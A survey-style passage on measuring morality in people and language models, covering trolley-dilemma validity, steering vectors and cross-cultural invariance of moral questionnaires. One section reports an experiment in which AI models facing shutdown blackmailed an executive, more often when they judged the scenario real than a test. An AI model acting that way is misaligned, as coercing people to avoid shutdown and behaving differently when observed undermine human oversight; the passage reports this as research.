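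Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". Their data are too imprecise to show this. The test statistic they report implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the real choice, which includes 2.14. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this and say the study was much too small for that test.

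It is also unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. On average, they were 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, although leaving out the most sceptical did not change the results. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, points out that the experiment also changed who the victims were and what harm they faced.

Later experiments did find a link between hypothetical answers and conduct. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or to have a third person receive one instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. In a later essay on these experiments, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". When the participants faced the same choice again, about a third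 switched, mostly to share out the pain fairly, a concern that a hypothetical question asked once would not reveal.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the tracks in the trolley problem with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered trolley problems four to five years earlier, and those answers predicted their choices about the real money. However, the new task kept the lever, the tracks and the trolley, so part of the agreement may come from the shared format.

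These experiments suggest that hypothetical answers help predict which people will act in a given way, but are a poor guide to how many will. More people sacrificed the single mouse when it was in front of them than in the hypothetical version, and FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the situation was real.

### General values and everyday behaviour

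Questionnaires about general values don't describe a situation, so they are further from conduct than scenarios are. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) tested how well such values predict what Dutch people say they do.

| Behaviour | Values measured | Extra variation explained, beyond age, gender and education |
|---|---|---|
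| Hours of informal care | Care and fairness (from the MFQ) | 0.1 points (not significant) |
| Following three kinds of Covid-19 rule | Loyalty, reciprocity, deference, fairness | 1.3 to 2.7 points |
| Eating meat substitutes | Care and fairness (from the MFQ) | 0.5 points |
| Eating meat substitutes | The same, plus care and fairness towards animals | 5.2 points |

Van den Berg and colleagues explain the weak results with four stages between holding a value and acting on it. A person must notice that the value is at stake, judge that it outweighs other values, form an intention despite temptation or social pressure, and carry out the intention. If people completed each stage 70 per cent of the time, they would act on the value in only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24 per cent of cases. Questions about animals probably predicted diet better because a person answering them had already done part of the noticing and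 judging.

The study probably understates the link somewhat, because its Covid-19 part measured each value with only three items, and the reliabilities of these scales were between 0.49 and 0.61. The largest effect, of fairness on social distancing, had a standardized coefficient of 0.15. A rough correction for unreliability in both measures raises this to 0.15/√(0.60 × 0.61) ≈ 0.25, which is still modest. But the behaviours were self-reported, and people who want to look good may exaggerate both their values and their compliance, which would inflate the measured link.

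Language models don't get tired or fear disapproval in the way people do, but the first stage applies to them too. A questionnaire makes it obvious that a moral question is at stake, whereas a model helping a user with a travel booking has to notice any moral question itself.

### Why someone accepts a sacrifice

Someone may choose to sacrifice one person to save five out of concern for the five, or because they don't mind hurting the one. In the mouse experiment, students who favoured sacrifices in the hypothetical dilemmas scored slightly higher on a measure of psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.24) and slightly lower on concern for others (−0.14). These correlations are small, with the larger accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation, and neither trait predicted the choice about the real mice. But they show why it is risky to call the answer "utilitarian". *Untested Assumptions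 and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) also objects that labelling action "utilitarian" and inaction "deontological" assumes the theory that two competing mental processes produce them, which is part of what the research should be testing.

Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed a way to separate the two motives in 2013, called process dissociation. It uses two versions of each dilemma. In the incongruent version, harming someone produces the better outcome, such as torturing a man to find bombs that will kill people. In the congruent version, the harm isn't worth it, because the bombs contain only paint. Let U be the probability that outcomes decide the response, and D the probability that aversion to harm decides it when outcomes do not. A respondent then rejects the harm with these probabilities:

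p(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

p(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = p(reject | congruent) − p(reject | incongruent)

D = p(reject | incongruent)/(1 − U)

Suppose that two models both accept the sacrifice in 60 per cent of incongruent dilemmas.

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
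|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

An ordinary set of trolley problems would give both models the same score, even though Model A responds much more to outcomes and is more averse to harm. Model B often accepts harm even when the harm does little good.

In 2018, Conway and colleagues used this method to re-examine the link with antisocial traits and found that they were associated with a lower D, not a higher U. That supports the suspicion that some people accept sacrifices because harm bothers them less. It also means that people with a high U can accept sacrifices out of real concern for the outcome.

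A language model that answers "unacceptable" to everything gets U = 0 and D = 1, so a habit of refusing produces the same D as a complete aversion to harm. Cases in which the moral rule requires action, like the doctor's promise, would distinguish the two.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, measures two attitudes separately. Respondents rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five are about impartial beneficence, for example that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life. Four are about instrumental harm, for example that it is right to harm an innocent person when that is necessary to help several others. Among ordinary people, the two scores are only weakly related, and people with more empathic concern tend to score higher on beneficence and lower on instrumental harm.

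Trolley problems test only willingness to harm some people to save others. If a "utilitarian" vector makes a model accept more sacrifices but doesn't raise its ratings of impartial beneficence, the vector has probably made the model more permissive about harm.

### How context changes a model's verdict

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how far verdicts carry over from a dilemma to close variants of it. In each dilemma, one option breaks a rule such as "do not kill". For example, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer had GPT-4o write up to three variants of each dilemma and reviewed them by hand. For the hostage dilemma, the consequentialist variant adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, the emotional variant adds the hostages' terrified screams,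 and the relational variant makes the hostages "your family". The full set had 302 original dilemmas and 585 variants. Each of 22 models answered each version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options.

Most models usually followed the rule in the original dilemmas. Nearly all became more likely to break it in the variants, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1 shifted less, by 4 to 5 points, and letting it reason before answering changed those figures by at most 1.5 points. Models that followed the rule more strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a model's verdict on the original dilemma is a poor predictor of how much it will shift. The shift also depended on the rule. Making the beneficiary a relative or friend raised the likelihood of breaking the rule by 16 points when the rule was not to deprive someone of pleasure,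 but by only 3 when it was not to deceive.

Some of this movement is reasonable, because preventing further crimes is an additional benefit that a model should consider. But the consequentialist and emotional variants are also at least ten words longer on average, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control with morally irrelevant additions. If adding ten words about the weather also shifted the models' answers by 5 points, most of the smaller shifts would not reflect moral considerations.

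They also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, most of them European.

| Variant | Shift in people towards breaking the rule | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points | 4 to 13 |
| Emotional | 10.5 points | 4 to 18 |
| Relational | 12.2 points | 5 to 19 |

Most models moved furthest on the consequentialist variant, where people moved least. Sauter and Schirmer treat this as a difference between models and people, but the intervals for people overlap so much that the order of the variants among people could easily be due to chance. The instructions also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotional and family considerations over calculation.

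The study also ranked the dilemmas by how much their emotional variants shifted judgments, and compared people's ranking with each model's. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, the highest rate, while OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on only 35 per cent. But OpenHermes's ranking of the shifts was closer to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the gap between the two doesn't establish which model is more like people. The results do show that agreement on the original dilemmas can't be used as a measure of agreement about what should change a verdict.

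### What the context vectors changed

Sauter and Schirmer then built a steering vector for each kind of context in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the difference in means between the variants and the original dilemmas. They gave more weight to dilemmas in which the variant had made the model more willing to break the rule. On 32 new dilemmas, adding a vector to the variants increased rule-breaking and subtracting it reduced rule-breaking, roughly in proportion to the steering strength α. They conclude that they can control the model's sensitivity to context.

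Their own control experiment suggests another interpretation. They also added the vectors to the original dilemmas, which contain none of the extra context.

| Vector | Rise in rule-breaking per unit of α, variants | Rise in rule-breaking per unit of α, original dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Emotional | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Relational | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

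Sensitivity to context is the difference between a model's answers with and without the context. Anyone deploying the steered model would steer it in both cases. At α = 5, the consequentialist vector would raise rule-breaking by about 11 points with the context and 12.5 without it, so the difference would shrink by 1.5 points instead of growing. The emotional and relational vectors show the same pattern. The vectors seem to make the model more likely to break rules in general, which is what the weighting selected for. The same problem arises with a supposed concern-for-harm vector that raises wrongness ratings for harmful and harmless acts alike.

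The side effects were also larger than the summary figures indicate. Sauter and Schirmer report a drop of 1 to 3 points on general benchmarks and ETHICS. That fits MMLU, where accuracy fell from 68.8 per cent to 65.7 at worst, but the ETHICS average fell by up to 4 points, from 65.5 to 61.5 per cent. On the justice and deontology parts of ETHICS, the model scored about 50 per cent at every steering strength, including zero. Its answers there were apparently no better than chance, so those two parts couldn't show any damage. The same vector lowered the average on the other three parts by 6.6 points.

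The largest change was on commonsense morality, where subtracting the emotional vector at full strength reduced accuracy from 70.8 to 58.6 per cent. Accuracy may have fallen because a model pushed towards strict rule-following calls more innocent acts wrong. Reporting errors separately for wrong and innocent acts would show whether this happened.

### What models say and what they do

In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues reported an early example of a mismatch between models' answers at different levels of abstraction. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each model was reasonably consistent within each instrument, but the foundations it rated as important on the questionnaire didn't match the violations it condemned in the vignettes. Nunes and colleagues called this hypocrisy, but that term is too strong because hypocrisy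 is a gap between words and deeds, and both instruments record only words. The mismatch is better read as a sign of weak convergent validity between two measures whose scales have the same names.

Testing conduct requires a task in which the model can act. Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several companies control of the email at a fictional firm. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many models blackmailed him, some after writing in their reasoning that this was unethical. A questionnaire item asking whether blackmail is wrong would probably not have predicted this behavior.

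The experiment left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so its blackmail rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Agent tasks also have validity problems. In this experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

A researcher could test this directly by giving the same model the same case as a question and as a task. In one conversation, the researcher describes a man's plan to leave his elderly father alone for the weekend and asks whether it is wrong. In another, the man asks the model to book his weekend trip, and the model has access to his calendar and messages, one of which mentions that his father cannot cook. The researcher records whether the model raises the problem before booking, then repeats the task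 with a father who cooks well. If a steering vector makes the model condemn the plan more often but doesn't change how often it raises the problem, the vector has changed the model's stated judgments but not its conduct in this task.

Answers to scenarios can support claims about how a model judges cases of the kind tested, if the answers stay the same when the wording and order change. Stronger claims also require other measurements.

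| Claim | Extra readout it needs |
|---|---|
| The model judges this way in general | New scenarios from different settings, including some in which the moral rule requires action |
| A vector makes the model more sensitive to harm | Matched cases with and without harm, with steering applied to both |
| The model accepts sacrifices out of concern for everyone | Congruent dilemmas, and questions about impartial beneficence |
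| The model acts on its judgments | Agent tasks that don't announce the moral issue, matched to questions about the same cases |
| A vector changes the model's conduct | The same agent tasks with and without steering, with a check that the steered model can still complete them |

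## Testing whether a moral questionnaire measures the same thing across cultures

In a 2021 survey that used the MFQ-2, the average purity score was 4.19 out of 5 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland. Egyptians may care more about purity, but the gap could also arise because an item means something else in translation or because one group chooses high numbers more readily. Psychologists look for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which holds when people with the same level of a construct respond alike regardless of their group. Researchers who compare a model's scores with human averages, or who build a vector from a questionnaire's items, also depend on the items working as they assume.

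### The factor model

The tests start from a simple model of how a person answers one item:

response = intercept + loading × construct + error.

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose level of the construct is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the construct rises by one unit, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers observe only the responses and estimate the rest from the items' averages and the correlations between them.

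Suppose that two groups have the same average level of concern for purity, 2.5, and that an item about chastity has a loading of 0.8 in both. Its intercept is 1.0 in group A and 1.5 in group B, perhaps because the translation for group B uses a milder word. The errors average out to zero, so the average answers are

group A: 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0

group B: 1.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.5.

A researcher comparing these averages would conclude that group B cares more about purity, although the two groups care equally. Purity scores in most countries in the 2021 survey had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9, so a false difference of half a point would look large.

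If only one of six purity items has this problem, the average over the six rises by 0.5/6 ≈ 0.08. The researcher can also detect the problem, because people in group B will answer that item higher than people in group A who gave the same answers to the other five. But if all six intercepts are half a point higher and the loadings are equal, the responses look the same as if group B's concern for purity were 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 units higher. A general readiness to agree can therefore produce a false difference that no test of invariance on these items will detect.

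### What researchers can compare at each level

Researchers test invariance in steps, each of which adds a requirement.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the construct is related to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |

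Metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships because adding half a point to everyone's answer in one group changes the group's average but not its correlations. Unequal loadings, however, can distort these comparisons. If the chastity item has a loading of 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in another, the same rise in concern for purity raises answers half as much in the second group. Religion might then seem to have half the effect on purity there, even if its real effect is the same.

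Some psychologists also require equal error variances for comparing raw scores, while others think configural or metric invariance is enough for many questions. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, describe this as an open dispute over rigour versus practicality. Equal intercepts matter most when researchers compare average levels across countries.

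### How to judge fit

A factor model implies a certain set of correlations between the items, and fit indices summarize how far the observed correlations differ from them. Two common indices both start from χ² − df, where χ² measures the total misfit and df is the number of degrees of freedom, meaning the observed quantities left over after estimating the model:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)/(χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √((χ² − df)/(df × (N − 1))).

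The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, and N is the number of people. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes. Researchers usually call a CFI of 0.95 good and 0.90 acceptable. The RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, and values below 0.06 count as good.

The RMSEA and CFI can disagree about how well a model fits. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, fitted the five-factor model to the MFQ-30 answers of 2,039 people in Britain and got χ² = 4,752 with 395 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is √(4,357/(395 × 2,038)) ≈ 0.074, which many researchers would accept, but the CFI was only 0.724. The CFI compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model that assumes the items are uncorrelated. When items correlate weakly, the baseline has less misfit, so the same misfit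 in the five-factor model is a larger share of it and the CFI is lower.

To test invariance, researchers fit a configural model, then a metric model with equal loadings across groups, then a scalar model with equal intercepts as well. They commonly reject the stricter model if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 or the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test for five items about whether good and evil are real forces. The CFI fell from 0.992 for the configural model to 0.947 for the metric model and 0.810 for the scalar model, so the scale failed at the metric level.

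Rudnev and colleagues then let the loadings of two items differ between groups, which brought the CFI back to 0.982. When they also used a method that tolerates small differences in every parameter, they concluded that average scores were comparable after all. Researchers who call a scale "invariant" therefore need to specify the level of invariance, the method and any items they exempted.

### The poor fit of the MFQ-30

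Zakharin and Bates list earlier results for the five-factor model of the full MFQ-30. Its CFI ranged from 0.68 among Swedish students to 0.88 in an online sample from Eastern Europe, never reaching 0.90. In the original developers' largest sample, of 26,014 Americans, the CFI was 0.824 and the RMSEA 0.048. The five-factor model usually fits better than models with fewer factors. This is evidence for several moral concerns rather than one or two, but it does not show that these 30 items measure them well.

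Zakharin and Bates used half of their British sample to look for a better model, adding factors step by step. They started with the five foundations and one factor for each of the questionnaire's two formats, since people may answer "how relevant is this?" differently from "do you agree?".

| Model | CFI | Parameters estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Five foundations and two format factors | 0.843 | 130 |
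| Individualizing and binding factors added | 0.901 | 161 |
| Two more foundations added | 0.918 | 172 |
| A left–right factor added | 0.950 | 202 |
| A factor for scoring high on everything added | 0.963 | 232 |

The care and fairness items stayed together, but the others regrouped. Loyalty split into two factors, one for country and one for family and community. Purity split into a factor about disgusting or unnatural acts and one that Zakharin and Bates call sanctity. The sanctity factor combines the items about God's approval and chastity with an authority item about the different roles of men and women.

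The final model also fitted the other half of the sample (CFI = 0.956) and four further samples, 11,496 people in total. Its lowest CFI was 0.932, in a sample of 452 Chinese students, for whom the plain five-factor model reached only 0.607. This is good evidence that question format and general response tendencies affect MFQ-30 scores.

The evidence for exactly seven foundations is weaker. The two new foundations account for only 0.017 of the 0.120 total improvement in fit. Zakharin and Bates did not test a model that combines the original five foundations with all the other added factors, so it is unclear how much worse that simpler model would fit. They also did not constrain the loadings or intercepts to be equal across samples, so good fit in each sample does not show that the Chinese and British averages are comparable.

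### Why two studies of many countries disagreed

De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, contrast two tests of the short form of the MFQ-30. In one, Iurino and Saucier could not reproduce the five factors in data from students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries they analysed, the model produced at least one correlation between foundations greater than 1, an impossible value that often means a model has more factors than the data can support. They then regrouped the items, but neither version of the new model ran properly in more than three of the last nine countries.

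Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz came to the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), using data from 30 societies. They divided the societies into WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD groups. According to Zakharin and Bates, the five-factor model had a CFI of 0.94 in both groups.

The choice of items could explain much of this disagreement. Doğruyol and colleagues describe their questionnaire as the short form, but Zakharin and Bates list it as only the 15 relevance items. Every result above 0.91 in Zakharin and Bates's list comes from a study that used only those items. When a questionnaire mixes two formats, items in the same format correlate with each other regardless of foundation, and a model with only five foundations can't account for those correlations. Using a single format removes this source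 of misfit.

Grouping countries together can also hide differences between them. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in half the countries of each group and 0.4 in the other half. The pooled loading will be about 0.6 in both groups, so the item will look invariant even though it works differently across countries. Iurino and Saucier fitted the model in each country separately, which exposes such differences but leaves only a few hundred people per country. Small samples make a complex model harder to estimate, which may explain some of the model's failures in their study.

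The two studies also use different standards. Doğruyol and colleagues call the model stable because the same five groups of items appeared in both sets of societies. But the loadings differed, so the questionnaire failed at the metric level. Neither study therefore supports comparing average scores across cultures.

A questionnaire can fail even if the theory behind it is sound. De Buck and Pauwels gave 1,496 students in Belgium the Dutch short form of the questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks how much someone would have to be paid to, for example, kick a dog in the head. The five-factor model did not converge for the questionnaire, but it had a CFI of 0.94 for the sacredness scale.

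Even so, the sacredness scale hardly separates the foundations. A single factor fitted it almost as well (0.90), and in a three-factor version the factors correlated between 0.71 and 0.84. Across the two instruments, loyalty and authority on the questionnaire correlated almost as strongly with sanctity on the sacredness scale (0.31) as with loyalty and authority (0.32), which is poor discriminant evidence by Campbell and Fiske's standard.

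Invariance can also be tested between cultural groups within one country. Zakharin and Bates cite a US study in which Davis and colleagues could not establish scalar invariance between Black and White participants.

### How researchers developed the MFQ-2

Atari, Haidt and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) by using data from several cultures to choose the items. They began with 116 statements and dropped the relevance format. After three rounds of testing in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, they had 50. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36. They also avoided items that would simply measure religiosity, such as one in the MFQ-30 that mentions God.

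Atari and colleagues' confirmatory model with six foundations had a CFI of 0.896 and an RMSEA of 0.052 across the 19 countries. They call this strong evidence of configural invariance, though the CFI is just under the usual minimum of 0.90. The fit is still better than most results for the full MFQ-30.

The researchers compared loadings and intercepts using a method called alignment. It searches for a solution in which most parameters are nearly equal and only a few differ a lot, without forcing them to be equal. By convention, comparisons of averages are acceptable if no more than 25 per cent of the parameters differ. Hardly any loadings differed, but the results for intercepts varied.

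| Foundation | Intercepts that differed between countries |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of its six items in each of 19 countries. For loyalty, 28 of them differed, and one more would have put it over the limit. The intercept for the worst item, about treating the human body like a temple, differed in ten countries. Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing purity averages. However, the percentage of intercepts that differ doesn't show how large the differences are. On another index from the same analysis, where 1 means full invariance, the purity intercepts score 0.989.

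Purity has the weakest support for comparing averages, yet it also shows the largest cultural differences. Its correlation with a country's cultural distance from the United States was 0.43, compared with 0.25 for loyalty and less for the other foundations. Differences in intercepts alone probably can't explain the gap of 1.68 points between Egypt and Ireland. They might explain the gap of 0.41 between Belgium (3.01) and Argentina (2.60), since Argentina accounted for six of the unusual purity parameters.

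Agreement with any MFQ-2 item raises the score, so a general tendency to agree or disagree would affect all six foundations. Japan has the lowest average on every foundation except purity, and by a wide margin on four of them. Its purity score of 2.63 is close to Ireland's 2.51, but it is only 0.10 below Japan's own average over the six foundations, while Ireland's is 0.82 below its own. If Japanese respondents avoid high numbers, they are more concerned about purity, relative to the other foundations, than the Irish are. If they are less concerned about everything, the raw scores are right. The alignment method can't distinguish these explanations, because a similar shift on every item looks the same as a real difference.

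The items that define a scale may also cover less than its name suggests. Only three of the six purity items loaded above 0.30 on the purity factor in the exploratory analysis, and they are about chastity, virginity until marriage and unusual sexual fetishes. The strongest loyalty items are all about one's country, while an item about loyalty within a sports team loaded only 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority.

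### Relations that change from country to country

Atari and colleagues also found that the equality and proportionality foundations correlated 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. With about 205 people per country, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 between countries. The actual standard deviation was 0.13, so most of the variation is probably real.

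The division into individualizing and binding foundations generalized even less. Atari and colleagues used network analysis, which looks for clusters of foundations that remain related after controlling for the rest. They found two clusters in only three of the 19 countries and a single cluster in the other 16. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another, but in Peru equality clustered with purity. Authority was the most strongly connected foundation in 14 countries, loyalty in three, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco.

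A tendency to agree with items whatever they say could also produce a single cluster, because it makes all six scores rise and fall together. Researchers could check this by adding reversed items, for which agreement lowers the score, and repeating the analysis.

Evidence about how the MFQ-2 relates to other measures comes mostly from one country. In a separate study of 1,410 people, 82 per cent of them in the United States, Atari and colleagues confirmed 17 of 18 predicted relationships, such as the one between care and empathic concern (r = 0.63). The MFQ-2 explained an average of 37 per cent of the variation in 30 outcomes, compared with 30 per cent for the MFQ-30. These are good results, but they don't show that care has the same relationship with empathy in Japan or Kenya.

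### The MFQ-2 in Ghana and elsewhere

Wild and colleagues re-analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, who had completed the MFQ-2 in English.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Six foundations | 0.980 | 0.043 |
| Six foundations under individualizing and binding | 0.978 | 0.044 |
| Two factors | 0.958 | 0.060 |
| One factor | 0.956 | 0.062 |

The model with six foundations fitted best. But even a single factor passed the usual CFI threshold of 0.95, so the threshold alone would not have shown that the questionnaire measures six things. Researchers also need to compare models and check the correlations between factors. In this sample, the two broader factors, individualizing and binding, correlated at 0.97, so they were almost indistinguishable. All the foundations except equality had loadings above 0.90 on their broader factor. Care and authority should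 therefore correlate at least 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79 in the hierarchical model.

The trainee teachers' average scores for care, loyalty and authority were all between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5. Items that nearly everyone agrees with can't distinguish people well, and this may have blurred the differences between foundations. The purity scale also had low internal consistency. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items are related, was 0.58, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

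Among the Ghanaian trainees, purity correlated only 0.19 with self-rated religiosity, compared with 0.72 in Atari and colleagues' mostly American sample. Correcting for the purity scale's low reliability (0.58) would raise the Ghanaian correlation only to about 0.25 (0.19/√0.58). But the trainees' religiosity, measured with a single question, averaged 8.1 out of 10, so there was less variation to explain. Comparing the two correlations also requires equal loadings in both samples, but Wild and colleagues tested invariance only between women and men, where it held at every level.

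Other studies mostly support the six foundations. Wild and colleagues cite a study from Turkey that found all six, and a study from the United States and Britain in which loyalty split into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation. This split is more credible because Zakharin and Bates had found a similar one in the older questionnaire.

In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to test for this split among about 1,200 people. They published their hypotheses and fit criteria before collecting data, and they will choose a model using half of the sample and test it on the other half. These steps help prevent them from adjusting a model until it fits.

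### Two kinds of cultural difference

People in two cultures may hold the same moral concern to different degrees. They may also not share the concern at all, because questionnaire items that belong together in one culture do not belong together in the other. Both are cultural variation in morality, but researchers can compare scores only in the first case.

Suppose that in country A one concern for keeping the body pure leads people both to value chastity and to prefer natural medicines. In country B, chastity depends on religion, and a preference for natural medicines depends on distrust of drug companies. Three people answer the two items:

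| Person | Chastity | Natural medicines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From country A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| From country B, religious | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| From country B, distrustful of drug companies | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A person from country A and two people from country B could all average 3 on a purity scale. For the person from country A, the score reflects a moderate concern for purity. The two people from country B disagree with each other on every item, so their averages don't measure a single concern and can't be meaningfully compared with an average from country A.

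If the items form the same concern in both countries and one has a higher intercept in country B, researchers can let that intercept differ and estimate people's levels from the other items. If the items don't form the same concern, no adjustment will make the scores comparable, but researchers can compare answers to single items or develop new scales for each country.

The changing relations between foundations are harder to classify. Atari and colleagues treat them as support for moral pluralism, and they can point out that the items formed the same six groups in all 19 countries. Height and weight also correlate more strongly in some populations than in others, yet they are the same quantities everywhere. But height is defined independently of weight, whereas on Cronbach and Meehl's account a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things. If authority is closely tied to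 care in one country and separate from it in another, the word may not refer to the same concern in both. To settle this, proponents of the theory would have to specify which relations must hold everywhere for a concern to count as authority, and which can vary.

### What this means for vectors

Anyone who builds a vector from a questionnaire's items accepts its grouping of those items. Suppose a model represents approval of chastity as (1, 0) and approval of natural medicines as (0, 1). Averaging the two gives a "purity" vector of (0.5, 0.5). Steering with it would raise both kinds of approval, which suits country A, where the two attitudes go together, but not country B, where they are unrelated. Translating the items into country B's language wouldn't help, because they would still be grouped together.

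The choice of instrument can change what a vector contains even within one culture. The purity items that load most strongly in the MFQ-2 are about sex, while the sanctity items in the Moral Foundations Vignettes are about physical disgust. Vectors built from these two sets of items may not be interchangeable, even if researchers call both "purity".

Scores used as readouts have the same problem. Yu and colleagues' fairness score, for example, averages equality and proportionality. Based on Atari and colleagues' figures, this average would correlate 0.86 with equality and 0.85 with proportionality in the United Arab Emirates. In Belgium, the correlations would be 0.85 and 0.49, because equality and proportionality are nearly unrelated there and people differ more on equality. The score would therefore mostly reflect equality in Belgium, but both concerns about equally in the United Arab Emirates.

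A researcher who wants a vector to represent a concern as people in a particular culture hold it should therefore first use responses from that culture to decide which items go together. The researcher should then build a separate vector for each small group of items, such as those on sexual conduct or bodily contamination, and average the vectors only if people's responses support treating the groups as one concern. Comparisons between languages, like the one between English and Chinese probes, need the same check. Data from people can't show whether a language model's own answers follow the factor model.

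## Testing whether human questionnaires apply to language models

Tests of invariance between countries compare hundreds of people from each country. Testing whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in people and in language models also requires a sample for the models, but it isn't obvious what that sample would consist of.

### What counts as a respondent

A respondent could be a model, a persona that a model plays, a wording of the prompt, or a single run of a prompt. Runs are the easiest to collect. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking a question 100 times gives a spread of answers, but 100 runs are not equivalent to 100 people.

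Factor analysis depends on correlations between items, which arise because people have different levels of the construct. In the factor model, the covariance between two items from the same scale is

loading₁ × loading₂ × variance of the construct.

If a model's concern for purity is the same in every run, the covariance between the purity items is 0 however good the items are. With 100 runs, chance will still produce correlations of around 0.1 in either direction, and factor analysis will sort these into meaningless factors.

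Many researchers also put each item in a separate conversation. Run 17 of one item then has no connection to run 17 of another, so the correlations between items depend on how the runs happen to be numbered. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation links the answers, but the model may then just be staying consistent with what it has already written.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's ratings vary between runs and between personas. They gave the MFQ-30 to 15 models, each playing 100 personas, and asked every question ten times at low randomness. Ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.31 points between runs, depending on the model, and 0.66 to 1.04 points between personas. They call stability between runs "moral robustness" and attribute it to the later stages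 of training, because models from the same company scored alike. But a company's models often share earlier training too, and stability at low randomness mostly shows how strongly a model prefers one digit.

Assigning personas to a model produces the variation in answers that repeated runs lack, but this variation is between the characters the model portrays. If religious characters endorse both chastity and obedience, the correlation shows that the model associates these views with religious people, not that a concern of its own underlies both answers. The results also depend on which characters the researcher picks.

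The remaining option is to treat each model as one respondent, which is how people usually read a model's score. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They left out factor analysis because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Companies also build many models from the same few base models, so 50 models provide less information than 50 unrelated people.

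### A personality item in people and in GPT-4

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's items using data from a particular population, so a score from outside that population needs new evidence. The trait itself may also have no counterpart in a model. They define measurement invariance formally as

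F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the construct and g is the group. This is stricter than requiring equal loadings and intercepts, because the errors must also have the same distribution.

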